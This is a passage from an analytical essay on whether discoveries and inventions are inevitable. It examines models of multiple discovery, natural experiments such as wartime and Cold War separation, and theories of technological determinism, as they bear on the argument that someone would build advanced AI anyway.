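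The ratios probably differ because some problems drew far more people than others. When m varies between discoveries, each ratio gives the average m in whichever of its two groups had fewer people per discovery. That average is 0.85 for discoveries that exactly two people made, 1.33 for those that three people made, and 1.76 for those that four people made. If m were 0.85, chance would leave about 43% of discoveries unmade, compared with 26% at 1.33 and 17% at 1.76.

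The average rises with the number of makers, so it must be below 0.85 for singletons and lower still for discoveries that nobody made. This counts against Merton's claim that singletons are multiples in principle. Under the model, if history ran again without the maker of a typical singleton, the chance that someone else would make the discovery is below 57%.

Unequal attention also increases the number of missed discoveries. Suppose that half of Price's 1,000 seekers work on 100 popular problems while the other half spread out over the remaining 900. On average, seekers would miss fewer than one of the popular discoveries but about 516 of the others, or 57%. They would miss about 517 in total, compared with 368 when attention was equal. There would also be about 193 multiples, half of them among the popular 100.

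Errors in the list could move these numbers in either direction. Simonton argued that compilers miss many multiples, especially those with few makers. If half of all doublets were missing from Merton's list, the first estimate would fall from 0.85 to 0.43, and the share of discoveries left unmade would rise from 43% to 65%. If some listed doublets involved copying, like Hancock's rubber, removing them would raise the estimate and lower the share left unmade.

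Merton wrote in 1963 that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn their attention to a problem. The Poisson model suggests that enough attention for a 95% chance of discovery means an m of about 3, and at that level about 84% of the discoveries made would be multiples. Potter's most generous count puts the share of multiples among famous inventions at 55%.

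### What the list can't tell us

Li and colleagues found the same excess of large groups in three other collections: 1,434 multiples that Simonton gathered over a decade of manual searching, 880 from the Protein Data Bank, and 624 that they identified from citations. For the last collection, they looked for influential papers that later authors cited without also citing the older work those papers referenced, which they took as a sign that the new work had replaced the old. They counted papers that had replaced the same older paper as multiples. One of their examples is Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who separately reformulated Kurt Gödel's 1931 results on the limits of mathematical proof.

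Their method is fairly good at finding papers on the same problem. A disruptive paper shared a field with the most highly cited of its references 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% for random pairing. The method is less good at showing that the authors worked independently. Another of their examples is the double helix, which they credit both to James Watson and Francis Crick and to Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, but Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray data.

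Li and colleagues conclude that the long tail contradicts the Poisson model but supports Merton's view that discoveries are inevitable. The tail does contradict the Poisson model, but it doesn't support Merton's view, because all four collections contain only discoveries that somebody made. They are compatible with a world that missed almost nothing and with one that missed most of what it could have found. Li and colleagues also accept that funding, infrastructure and collaboration shape how and when breakthroughs happen, so their claim of inevitability is only that the breakthroughs will happen some day.

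The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner had challenged the simple Poisson model on different grounds in 1983. In Price's example, seekers carry on regardless of what others have found, but scientists learn of others' results from journals. Brannigan and Wanner argued that a model of multiples has to include communication, since news of one success makes a second independent success less likely.

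Simonton defended the chance model in 1986 with six computer simulations. They started from the same random process and added complications, including communication of successes and failures, the exhaustion of possible discoveries, and differences in the probability of success. All six produced the same distribution of doublets, triplets and larger groups, but they differed in how many discoveries nobody made.

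This result helps his case for chance, because a realistic model with communication can produce the same pattern as the simple model. It also undermines the conclusion people draw from the model that a particular share of discoveries goes unmade. Suppose we add to Price's example 500 possible discoveries that nobody ever looks for. The number of unmade discoveries rises from 368 to 868, but the numbers of singletons and multiples stay the same, so no list of actual discoveries could reveal the difference.

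The chance that a discoverer would have been replaced is a more secure estimate, because problems that nobody worked on don't affect it. It is still 63% in the enlarged example. The real figure could be higher than a list suggests because, as Merton argued, some potential replacements dropped the problem after hearing it had been solved. The model can't be used to estimate how many did.

### How long the wait would be

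The Poisson model gives the chance of a replacement but not when it would come. Clancy estimates the timing by treating the chance of being beaten to a result as a hazard rate, the chance per year that something happens given that it has not happened yet. He supposes that a researcher needs one year to take an idea to publication and has a 2–3% chance of being beaten during that year. If the researcher drops the idea and the chance that someone else publishes it stays at 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is 54–67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰).

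| Chance per year that someone makes it | Still unmade after 20 years | Years until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | about 690 |
| 0.8% | 85% | 86 |
| 2% | 67% | 34 |
| 3% | 54% | 23 |
| 10% | 12% | 7 |

Clancy estimates that 8% of patents were reinvented over a decade, which gives the 0.8% annual rate if spread evenly. For important ideas, he uses a hypothetical rate of 10% a year. Twenty years at that rate is equivalent to a Poisson m of about 2.1, so the two methods agree if we choose the same period and the same amount of attention.

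The results depend on how long a project takes. If the 2–3% risk is spread over a two-year project, the yearly rate is about half as high, and 74–82% of ideas are still unmade after 20 years.

Clancy names two weaknesses in his calculation. The first is that the rate may not be constant. It could rise as people fill in the surrounding knowledge, or fall as the field loses interest. A constant rate of 2.5% a year would leave 60% of ideas unmade after 20 years. If the rate started there and doubled every five years, only 13% would remain unmade. If it halved every five years, 79% would. Measuring how often scientists are beaten to results today can't distinguish between these cases, because it gives only the starting rate.

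Data on later reinvention would help, but publishing an invention discourages much of its reinvention. Lück and colleagues studied what happened when the American patent office began publishing applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted them. Earlier publication reduced later applications that overlapped with pending ones by 5–15%. So some inventors had repeated work they couldn't have known about, but most overlapping applications continued even when a search could have found the earlier one. Patent rejections are therefore a poor measure of how many people would have made an invention independently.

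The second weakness is that the calculation treats all ideas as equally likely to be discovered. Suppose there are 100 ideas, 90 with a 1% yearly chance of discovery and 10 with a 16% chance. The average is 2.5%, but after 20 years about 74 ideas remain undiscovered, not the 60 that a uniform rate would predict. Almost all of them are among the neglected 90, and each popular idea has only a 3% chance of remaining undiscovered. The average rate therefore overstates the chance of discovery for ordinary ideas and greatly understates it for popular ones.

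Real ideas do appear to differ in this way. Hill and Stein found that promising proteins drew more teams. They also found that papers on proteins with more than one discoverer received about 26 citations over the next five years, compared with 17 for the others. Citations come after publication, so this comparison is weaker evidence than their test with predicted citations that people recognised the proteins' value beforehand.

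### Importance seen in advance and importance seen afterwards

Clancy concludes that ideas people can recognise in advance as important probably have backups, while most others don't. He thinks it plausible that nobody would have reproduced most individual papers or patents within two decades if they had never existed. But the main body of science and technology would be fairly robust, because the largest advances attract many more people. The fragile ideas are those that are "important in retrospect but not in prospect".

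An informal experiment suggests how much difference recognising a problem can make. Simonton's *Creativity in Science* describes how the psychologist and economist Herbert Simon asked eight applied mathematicians, on separate occasions, for one smooth function to fit data that followed a straight line at small values and an exponential curve at large values. Within minutes, five of the eight had found Max Planck's formula for the radiation of a hot body, part of the work for which Planck won a Nobel Prize.

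If each mathematician had a five in eight chance, the chance that three of them would all fail is only about 5%. But Simon had already solved much of the problem by telling them which two patterns to join, and they did not have to explain why the formula was true. Some may have half-remembered the formula from their training. The experiment is therefore better evidence that many people can solve a well-posed problem than that Planck was easy to replace.

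Other people had seen the effects of X-rays before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them, but had not recognized a problem to investigate. Röntgen made the discovery in 1895 while working with cathode rays, after he noticed an image of his own bones on a photographic plate. According to Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, two men in Pennsylvania had made similar pictures six years earlier and filed them away. William Crookes, who invented the type of tube Röntgen used, had noticed that photographic plates fogged near it, but he thought the equipment was faulty and complained to the manufacturer.

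These earlier sightings show that many people had the opportunity to discover X-rays, which raises the hazard rate even if nobody was looking for them. At least two of those opportunities passed without result. The rate depends on how many people encounter an anomaly and on how likely each of them is to investigate it, and the sightings are good evidence only about the first. Some historians nevertheless take them as evidence that the discovery was inevitable.

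Penicillin had a much longer gap. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria around it in a dish. Ione writes that others had made similar observations fifty years earlier, but only Fleming's work led to antibiotics. A list that counted the earlier observers as discoverers would make penicillin a multiple and suggest that Fleming was easy to replace. If we count only people whose work led to a usable drug, the same history is evidence of a long wait.

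Even when a discovery is accidental, people may have seen its importance in advance. Simonton distinguishes true serendipity, in which people find something they were not looking for, from pseudo-serendipity, in which they find what they wanted by an unexpected route. Fleming's discovery was of the first kind. Simonton's table of accidental discoveries also includes Louis Daguerre's photographic process, but Daguerre had been trying to fix images, and so had William Henry Fox Talbot in England. An accident of this second kind can determine who succeeds and by what method without making the goal depend on one person.

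To tell which kind of idea it is, we have to look at what people believed before the discovery, but the discovery changes those beliefs. After Röntgen announced his result, physicists in many countries took up X-rays within months. Their number shows how many people could have done the work once they knew the rays existed, but it greatly overstates how many were likely to find them in 1894.

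## Cases where discoverers were removed or kept apart

Counts of multiple discoveries describe people who worked in parallel. They can only suggest, with the help of a model, what would have happened without one of those people. A few events come closer to an experiment because a leading scientist died, or because a war, a border or an ocean kept one group from learning what another knew.

### When a leading scientist is missing

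People often use Albert Einstein to test whether others could replace a genius. By 1904 Henri Poincaré had written that moving observers' clocks would show their own local time, and by 1905 Hendrik Lorentz had much of the mathematics of special relativity. Kelly tells this story in *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009) to show that others were close behind Einstein. But he also quotes Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson, who says that neither man could make Einstein's conceptual leap even after reading his paper. Lorentz continued to believe in the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light, and Poincaré had not fully given it up when he died in 1912.

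Isaacson thinks someone else would have found the theory, "but not for at least ten years or more". Kelly concludes that the greatest genius can get "maybe 10 years" ahead of the inevitable, which turns Isaacson's minimum into something like a maximum. Neither figure can be checked. The case is still a useful warning about counting rivals, because most lists would include Lorentz and Poincaré as serious competitors, yet neither was on course to complete the theory.

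*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, compares the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely with similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published more. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and his co-authors infer that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a field's leader while the leader is alive.

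The fields didn't collapse, and some probably gained. But the newcomers took the fields in new directions, so they replaced the star's contribution to output without necessarily making the discoveries the star would have made. The study can't show whether anyone made those discoveries later, because nobody knows what they would have been.

### The First World War

Before 1914, scientists in Europe and America read each other's journals and met at international conferences. The First World War divided them into two camps, and after it ended, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from the Central Powers (Germany, Austria-Hungary and their allies). *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses this division to study what happens when research communities lose contact.

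Journals from enemy countries began arriving more than a year late, and conferences with speakers from both sides largely stopped until well after the war. Clancy reports that the share of citations to papers from the other side fell 85% from its pre-war level.

To see whether the two sides kept working on the same topics, Iaria and colleagues translated paper titles into English, reduced the words to their stems and used latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that groups words by topic. They then measured how similar each title was to the five closest titles from its own country, from other countries on the same side and from the enemy side. Before the war, an American paper on electricity was about as close to its nearest German and Austrian counterparts as to its nearest American ones. After 1914, the similarity to enemy papers fell every year until the war ended. It then stopped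 falling but didn't fully recover, and relations between the two sides remained cold.

The two communities started from the same knowledge but moved apart within four years, which suggests that knowledge alone does not fix the next step in each field. The evidence is limited, though. Titles show what a paper is about but not what it found, so the two sides may have made some of the same discoveries while working on a different mix of subjects. Governments at war also wanted different things from their scientists, which may explain some of the divergence. The separation was only partial, so complete isolation might have produced a larger divergence.

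The war also slowed research. Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from home. Both groups lived through the war, so the comparison removes much of the effect of its general disruption. They found that the scientists who had relied on foreign research published fewer papers in top journals, produced less research that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new scientific words, including words that later appeared in patents. The loss was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%.

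This is evidence of spillover, and it weakens a simple version of the replaceability claim, in which the other groups carry on at the same speed when one drops out. Here the others slowed because they had been using the missing group's results. The war cut off whole countries, so losing a single laboratory would normally have a much smaller effect, unless its work was among the best in its field.

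Separation didn't always prevent duplication. Kelly writes that Konrad Zuse had a working prototype of a programmable binary computer in Germany in 1941, a few years before the work for which John von Neumann usually gets credit. People in Britain and the United States learned of Zuse's machine only decades later. In 1948, two German physicists at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris made a transistor about two months after Bell Labs did.

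A laboratory in Paris also invented the transistor in 1948, independently of Bell Labs. Westinghouse saw no market for it in France and closed the laboratory, while the French put their research money into nuclear power. The United States was modernising its telephone system and invested heavily in semiconductors. Without Bell Labs, someone would still have invented the transistor in 1948, but the semiconductor industry might have started much later.

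### Soviet and American mathematics

The Cold War kept two large groups of mathematicians apart for much longer. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) is mainly about what happened to American mathematicians when Soviet mathematicians arrived after 1992, but it also documents how far the two countries' work had diverged.

From the 1930s, Andrei Kolmogorov developed important results in probability and built a school at Moscow State University. His student Vladimir Arnold solved a famous problem posed by David Hilbert and later founded the field of symplectic topology. American mathematicians did far less work in these areas than expected for the size of their profession, which Borjas and Doran attribute to the lack of an American equivalent to Kolmogorov and Arnold. They also quote Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician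 who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A Soviet mathematician was able to help him because his own colleagues had worked extensively on such problems.

The Diaconis story is one anecdote, and he presumably told it because it was striking. But American citations of Soviet papers also rose sharply once contact resumed, which suggests that the papers contained much that the Americans hadn't already worked out.

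The value of the Soviet results is less clear. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), NBER's summary of Borjas and Doran's study, reports that more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated and about 30% of them settled in the United States. Americans whose research overlapped most with Soviet work became less productive and less likely to write exceptionally successful papers, and some moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The newcomers' output made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they greatly increased the total amount of mathematics.

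Clancy offers two explanations for why the reunion didn't have a bigger effect. The most important ideas may have crossed the Iron Curtain all along, or mathematicians on both sides may have discovered them independently. Independent discovery would support the view that if one person doesn't make an important discovery, someone else will. If the ideas crossed the Curtain, the small effect would reveal little about that view. A third possibility is that the number of university posts and journal pages limited how many papers could be published, in which case counting papers would miss a gain in knowledge.

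If a result had only a 2–3% chance of being rediscovered each year, as in Clancy's hazard calculation, complete isolation would have left most Soviet results unknown in America. He suggests a better test, which is to check how many of the 100 most cited Soviet papers that never reached the West had a Western counterpart. Without such a test, the case is good evidence that whole areas of mathematics can remain underdeveloped in one country for decades, but weak evidence about the greatest results.

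### The Americas and Eurasia

The longest separation in the record is in Barnett and colleagues' Aztec example. The similarities they list include irrigation, street grids, currency, terraced fields, dyed cotton clothing, monumental stone buildings, tax bureaucracies and standing professional armies, all under a monarch. They also write that civilisations far apart independently developed metallurgy, the wheel, writing and bureaucratic states, and infer that certain technical and social structures "must emerge at given developmental stages".

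Kelly also cites the archaeologist John Rowe, who listed 60 features common to the ancient Mediterranean and the high Andes, including slingshots, boats made of bundled reeds, bronze mirrors with handles and boards for counting with pebbles. Kelly's other example is the blowgun, which hunters in the Amazon and in Southeast Asia both developed. Both groups used padded darts with poisoned tips, held the pipe with both hands near the mouth and moved its end in small circles while aiming. So many shared details are hard to attribute to chance, and they fit the idea that people with the same problem and materials often find the same solution.

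Kelly also tried to measure whether inventions came in the same order in different regions. He used a catalogue by John Troeng of 53 prehistoric innovations that had separate origins in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in East Asia and Australia. People in the Americas also came up with 22 of them. On a scale where 1 means identical sequences, Kelly calculated a correlation of 0.93 across the first three regions and 0.85 when he included the Americas. Some of the order is unavoidable, since textiles require thread. But Kelly also reports regularities with no obvious cause, such as rock art always coming before sewing.

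These correlations are weaker evidence of inevitability than they look. Troeng's list contains only innovations that appeared in all three Old World regions. It leaves out anything that one region invented and the others didn't, so it can't show how often inventions recur. Kelly's analysis was informal, and he acknowledges that the dates are loose and the records incomplete.

The wheel is the clearest problem for the list that Barnett and colleagues give. Kelly dates its invention in the Old World to about 3000 BCE. In the Americas, archaeologists have found wheels only on toys, and have found no carts, potter's wheels or rotating millstones. Farmers there never turned the hoe into a plough. Kelly reasonably argues from the wheel's absence that American technology developed independently, since borrowers would surely have borrowed it. But its absence also means that one of the most useful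 inventions in history did not become a working technology on two continents over roughly 4,500 years, even though the toys show that some people there had the idea.

A common explanation is that Mesoamerica had no large animals to pull carts. This is a reasonable explanation for the lack of carts, but not for the lack of potter's wheels. It also changes the claim that invention follows once the prerequisites are in place, because the prerequisites now have to include the right animals, terrain and demand. The more prerequisites we add after the fact, the less the claim predicts.

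Fortier-Dubois, whose work on a historical tech tree appears in the magazine Asterisk, counts three or four independent inventions of writing, which is strong evidence that it recurs. But a society could become large and hierarchical without it. In *No True Scotland* (2026), Maas cites Cahokia, a city near present-day St Louis that dominated its region with no writing system. He also notes that the Indus Valley civilisation had cities, trade and a script but was much more egalitarian than other early states. Neither case fits the idea that particular social structures must emerge at a given stage.

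Uneven survival also distorts the comparison. In the second century CE, the Kushans built wooden towers near modern Peshawar that may have been 400 to 700 feet tall. Lightning repeatedly set them on fire, and they eventually burned down. Stone buildings survive, and archaeologists find them on every continent, so a list of shared achievements will overrepresent stone. Societies that built in wood may have diverged in ways nobody can now see.

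A reply to Mechanize's essay, published by the Cosmos Institute, separates two of the essay's ideas. It accepts that a new technology leads many people to see the next one, often at the same time, but objects to the idea that a problem usually has only one solution. The ancient cases support the first idea better than the second. People on several continents independently worked out how to farm, but they grew different crops and transported the harvest in different ways.

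### Do premodern societies count?

A determinist can respond that the absence of wheels in Mesoamerica reveals little about modern industry. In his essay, Maas mainly argues against dismissing premodern cases in this way. He examines several common tests for which societies count as truly technological and finds that none draws a defensible line.

One common test is whether a society had the expected features, such as monumental buildings, roads and a standing army. Maas points out that this makes the argument for convergence circular, because if we count only societies with those features as civilisations, all civilisations will have converged on them. The same problem affects the Aztec comparison, because Barnett and colleagues include several of these features in their list. Other tests, such as whether a society treated its people well or outlasted its neighbours, would exclude technologies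 that plainly mattered.

Maas takes more seriously the view that earlier societies matter only to the extent that they led to the Industrial Revolution, but he objects that historians disagree about what caused it. If the cause was cheap coal, few earlier technical choices were relevant, but if it was a package of manufacturing techniques, many were. He concludes that we should consider premodern cases, including cases of convergence, and weigh each one on its merits.

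The economic historian Robert Heilbroner had already given the best reason to treat modern cases differently. In a chapter that Maas quotes, he argued that capitalism acts as an "economic force field" that guides technical change, making its path more regular in the 19th-century United States than in ancient China or Rome. A firm that ignores a cheaper method loses customers to one that adopts it, whereas an ancient state could ignore such a method for centuries. The historian Peter Perdue replied that premodern agrarian societies also changed, and that the Industrial Revolution was a less sharp break than people once thought. Maas adds that slow change can make the effects of a single invention easier to study, because the next one doesn't arrive so soon.

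Heilbroner's point is plausible, and it should reduce the weight of ancient cases, but it applies to the Aztec similarities as much as to the missing wheel. Barnett and colleagues can't use Aztec street grids as evidence about the future of AI and then dismiss Aztec transport as premodern. Setting aside all preindustrial cases would also remove their best evidence of independence, since no modern societies have been isolated from each other for anything like 10,000 years.

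### Long waits

We can also test whether inventions appear soon after they become possible, even when no discoverers were removed or kept apart, by comparing the two dates. In *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?*, excerpted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, Potter starts with the maser, a device that amplifies microwaves and led to the laser. Historian Joan Bromberg found that its scientific and technical predecessors had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them. Potter had also written about wind power, which took a long time to spread after it became technically possible.

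He then asked Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to estimate when someone could first plausibly have made each of a list of major inventions up to 1970, and when making it would first have been straightforward. Claude gave estimates for 166 inventions. Of these, 64% were made within 50 years of the earliest plausible date, and 90% within 50 years of the earliest straightforward date. But 30 were made more than 100 years after the earliest plausible date, and eight of those more than 1,000 years after it.

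The gaps became much shorter over time. Of the 30 inventions with gaps over a century, 29 came before 1900. For all 60 inventions after 1900, the straightforward date was within 50 years of the actual one, and for 75% it was within 10. This is the best evidence in the section for the claim that invention follows quickly, and it fits Heilbroner's view that modern technical change is more regular. Even so, about 15 of the 60 had gaps of 10 to 50 years, which is a long time when asking whether a decision could delay an invention.

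Potter calls the results an AI's best guess and says he "wouldn't swear" to their accuracy. There are also two reasons to think the true waits are longer. Histories usually explain an invention by what came shortly before it, so a model trained on them may place the straightforward date too close to the actual date. Potter's list, like the lists of multiples, also leaves out anything that nobody has made yet, however long it has been possible.

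Some of the longest gaps depend partly on how the invention is defined. Someone could have built the "dandy horse", a two-wheeled wooden forerunner of the bicycle, in antiquity, but it wasn't much use, and practical bicycles needed the better manufacturing of the late 19th century. Other inventions had to wait for demand. Elisha Otis's safety brake for lifts had little purpose until people wanted lifts, and barbed wire probably had little until people wanted to fence very large areas of grazing land. Inventions such as the safety pin, James Neilson's hot blast for iron furnaces and Thomas Blanchard's lathe for copying shapes would apparently have been useful earlier, but nobody thought of them. Potter allows that there may have been good reasons for the delay.

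Fortier-Dubois has assembled a tree of more than 1,550 technologies and over 1,700 connections between them, mostly from Wikipedia. The tree supports Barnett and colleagues on one point, because every technology in it except the first stone tools descends from something earlier. But it also contains some very long delays. People had water clocks at least 3,500 years ago and blown glass about 2,000 years ago, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after the first fully mechanical clocks, which are far more complicated. Fortier-Dubois dates old inventions by the earliest surviving evidence, so earlier hourglasses may have left no trace, but the gap is about 1,300 years, and the delay would still be long if the date were off by a few centuries.

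His examples also suggest why waits can be long even when all the parts exist. The revolver, for instance, influenced the movie camera. Samuel Colt's handgun inspired the astronomer Pierre Janssen, who built a revolving camera to photograph Venus crossing the sun in 1874. Janssen inspired the physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey, and Marey probably inspired Thomas Edison. Each step depended on someone noticing something in another field. More recently, in 2004, researchers used sticky tape, which had been on sale since the 1930s, to peel single-atom layers of carbon, called graphene, from graphite. They also needed instruments that could detect such thin layers, but few people would have expected sticky tape to be a prerequisite.

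### What would recur if history ran again

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that if the history of life were rewound and run again, the result would be radically different. Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* (2022), applies the same thought experiment to technology. He argues that path dependence, in which early events determine which of several workable technologies wins, is probably quite strong. Inventors have explored only some of the enormous number of ways to combine existing technologies, and have done so rather haphazardly. The few options that get an early lead, often by accident, then attract more users and research, which keeps them ahead.

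But Clancy also thinks there are limits. Most possible combinations may be useless, so inventors would keep arriving at the same few good ones. The laws of nature are the same everywhere, and people can probably discover them by many routes. Inventors, unlike evolution, can also look ahead. Clancy concludes that policy can greatly affect the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major kinds will tend to appear eventually in some form.

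Cases of separation mostly support the view that groups working apart arrive at the same kinds of invention. Farming, writing and cities arose more than once with no contact, Zuse developed a computer in wartime Germany separately from the Allied work, and two laboratories independently made transistors in 1948. The details and dates differed, however, and these sometimes matter more than the kind of invention. Mesoamericans had the wheel as a toy but did not use it for transport, and American mathematicians had probability theory but lacked much of what Kolmogorov's school had built on it. Delays varied too much to give a general rule. They lasted thousands of years for some ancient technologies and decades for parts of mathematics, while most major inventions of the 20th century took less than ten years from the point when they became straightforward.

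Clancy's conclusion is weakest on major kinds of technology that no society has developed, because the lists of convergence leave those out too.

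## Technological determinism and its critics

Groups working independently have often arrived at the same kinds of invention. To extend that pattern to advanced AI, we need an explanation for it and some reason to think the explanation still applies. Technological determinism offers an explanation. Its two theses are that technology develops along a path of its own and that technology shapes society. The claim that someone will build advanced AI anyway depends mainly on the first thesis and much less on the second, since a person can believe that factories transformed society and still think their owners could have built different factories.

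The essay collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994) traces the modern debate to Karl Marx, who wrote that the hand-mill produces a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill a society with industrial capitalists. Robert Heilbroner revived the debate among historians of technology in 1967, and his article is still the clearest argument that technology develops along a fixed path.

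### Heilbroner's fixed sequence

Heilbroner (1967) argued in *Do Machines Make History?* that technology had to develop in the order that it did. In his view, the steam-mill followed the hand-mill because it was the next stage on a single path of advance, and no society could reach nuclear power before it had gone through an age of electricity. He limited this claim to societies that want to develop technology for production. He also distinguished inventing a machine from putting it to use, noting that Hero of Alexandria made a steam engine long before anyone ran a mill with one.

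His evidence starts with simultaneous invention, which he took as a sign that inventors work along a definite frontier of knowledge rather than picking ideas at random. He admitted that "simultaneity" was an impressionistic idea, so he added that inventions with the same purpose tend to arrive in clusters. He quotes S. C. Gilfillan, who had counted 21 basically different means of flying, at least eight methods of geophysical prospecting and four ways to make uranium explosive. The clusters are decent evidence that people with the same knowledge pursue the same goals. But 21 ways of flying fit poorly with the idea of a single avenue of development, because they suggest that flight was likely but its form was open.

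Heilbroner also pointed to the absence of technological leaps. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. This rules out inventions that come much too early, but it doesn't limit how late they can come.

His remaining evidence was that technology seemed predictable. He suggested that many scientists would be willing to forecast general capabilities 25 or even 50 years ahead. Their willingness would not show that the forecasts were accurate, and he did not check any old forecasts against what happened. He noted that modern forecasters mostly projected lines of scientific advance, or the functions technology would perform, and avoided saying which specific machines would work.

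Heilbroner then gave two deeper reasons for expecting technologies to develop in a sequence. What people can build depends on what they know, and on whether they have the skill and industry to make it. James Watt and Matthew Boulton understood their steam engine well enough but struggled to fit the piston to the cylinder. Charles Babbage's calculating machine failed because it came too soon. A change in one product also requires many other industries to adapt, which takes specialised firms and a large stock of capital.

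These constraints, like the tech tree Barnett and colleagues describe, limit how early a technology can appear, but not how late. Heilbroner himself wrote that his evidence was not "proof" and only made the idea plausible enough to deserve empirical study.

In his account, social forces move a society along the path. Some societies put little effort into invention. Others reward it in war or the arts but neglect production, and few people buy labour-saving machines where labour is cheap. His best example is the system of interchangeable parts, which appeared in France and then independently in England but failed to take root in either country because there was too little government interest and market demand. It succeeded in the United States, which had government support, high wages and no guild traditions. Two of the three countries therefore had the idea and made little of it, though on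 a list of multiples this would count as a strong case for inevitability.

Heilbroner adopted what William James called "soft determinism" on the other thesis, that technology shapes society. A steam-powered factory needs workers who arrive at fixed hours, whoever owns it, but the Soviet Union ran similar machines under a different political system. Heilbroner was sure the computer would bring technicians and bureaucrats, but he could not say whether capitalists or commissars would employ them. Engineers had credited the typewriter with bringing women into offices, and Gilfillan replied that Japan had women office workers and almost no typewriters.

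Heilbroner concluded that determinism was a problem of a particular period. Under capitalism, and under a socialism that maximises production, technical change looks like an outside force because markets spread it and no institution yet has much power to guide it. He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967. His determinism is therefore conditional, unlike the Mechanize essay's, because he thought the force would weaken if the institutions changed.

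### Three senses of determinism

The political scientist Bruce Bimber, who wrote a chapter in the same collection, argued that people use "technological determinism" for three different ideas.

- In the normative sense, a society judges its practices only by efficiency and productivity and stops asking political or ethical questions about them. Technology then seems to run by itself, but only because people have adopted those standards.
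- In the sense of unintended consequences, technologies have effects that nobody foresaw or can control.
- In the nomological sense (from the Greek for "law"), the laws of nature and the existing state of technology allow only one future, and social change follows from it whatever anyone wants.

The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?*, a review of the collection, explains that Bimber defined "technological" and "determinism" so strictly that only the nomological sense qualified, with Heilbroner as its representative. He excluded the normative sense because its causes are people's values. He also excluded unforeseen effects, because laws and wars have them too and an unpredictable result is almost the opposite of a determined one. Bimber concluded that a theory of history meeting the nomological standard would be implausible. I think Heilbroner's many qualifications make him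 a poor fit for that standard if it leaves no room for government support or the price of labour.

By these definitions, the Mechanize essay makes a mixed claim when it calls the future "predetermined by hard physical constraints combined with unavoidable economic incentives". The physical constraints are law-like, but the incentives come from markets, property and rivalry between states. By Bimber's standard this is largely an economic argument, and it depends mostly on the incentives being unavoidable. If taxes, liability rules or a treaty changed the incentives, the outcome could change under the same physical constraints.

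Still, the claim that "someone will build it anyway" can be true even if nomological determinism is false. It requires only that several capable actors have strong enough reasons to build that removing one of them makes little difference. The essay goes further and predicts the same technologies "in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way". That prediction is about the form technologies take as well as whether they exist, and form is what critics of determinism have studied most closely.

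### Who chooses the design

Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker gave the critics their best-known method in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). They identify the groups of people who care about an object, ask what problem each group thinks the object solves or causes, and follow the groups' dispute until one design becomes standard. Andrew Feenberg's *Critical Constructivism* credits this attention to "actors" with freeing the study of technology from determinism and its supposed imperatives. *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, a guide to the approach, says that innovation does not run in a straight line from theory to application to product.

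Pinch and Bijker's main example is the bicycle. The penny-farthing, the common design of the 1870s, had pedals fixed directly to the front wheel, so a larger wheel carried the rider further with each turn of the pedals. Young men liked it for racing and showing off, and the danger was part of the appeal. Women in long skirts and older men found it unsafe or impossible to ride. Pinch and Bijker call this interpretive flexibility, meaning that different groups understood the same object differently and so wanted different improvements.

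The air tyre caused a similar dispute. John Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration, but vibration did not bother sporting cyclists, and many people thought the tyre ugly. When riders with air tyres began to win races, the sporting cyclists accepted the tyre as a way to go faster. By the late 1890s the low bicycle with a chain drive and air tyres had become standard.

Riders clearly influenced how the bicycle reached that design, but it is less clear that they could have settled on a different one. The chain drive let a small wheel go as fast as a large one, and the air tyre made the bicycle faster and more comfortable, so the winning design suited both racers and cautious riders. Pinch and Bijker give strong evidence that the outcome looked uncertain at the time, but to show that it was contingent, they would also need to identify a rival design that could have lasted. None of these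 disputes put the existence of some kind of pedalled two-wheeler in doubt.

David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) describes two rival ways that American engineers had to automate metal-cutting machines after the Second World War. In record-playback, a skilled machinist made one part while the machine recorded the movements, which it could then repeat. In numerical control, engineers calculated the movements in an office and put them on punched tape. The US Air Force paid to develop numerical control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then paid for more than a hundred of the machines in its contractors' factories. Record-playback received little support. Noble argued that managers and officers preferred numerical control partly because it took decisions away from machinists, many of whom belonged to strong unions.

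There is a good technical objection to David Noble's argument that managers chose numerical control over record-playback partly to gain control over unionized machinists. Aircraft makers needed curved parts that no machinist could cut accurately by hand, and record-playback could only repeat a machinist's movements. Numerical control would probably have been adopted for that work whatever managers thought about unions. The objection is weaker for small workshops, which had simpler needs and less money. Noble also found that factories still needed skilled operators to watch and correct the new machines, so managers gained less control than they had hoped. Automatic machine tools of some kind were coming either way, but who would direct them was at least partly open, much like the present question of whether AI assists workers or replaces them.

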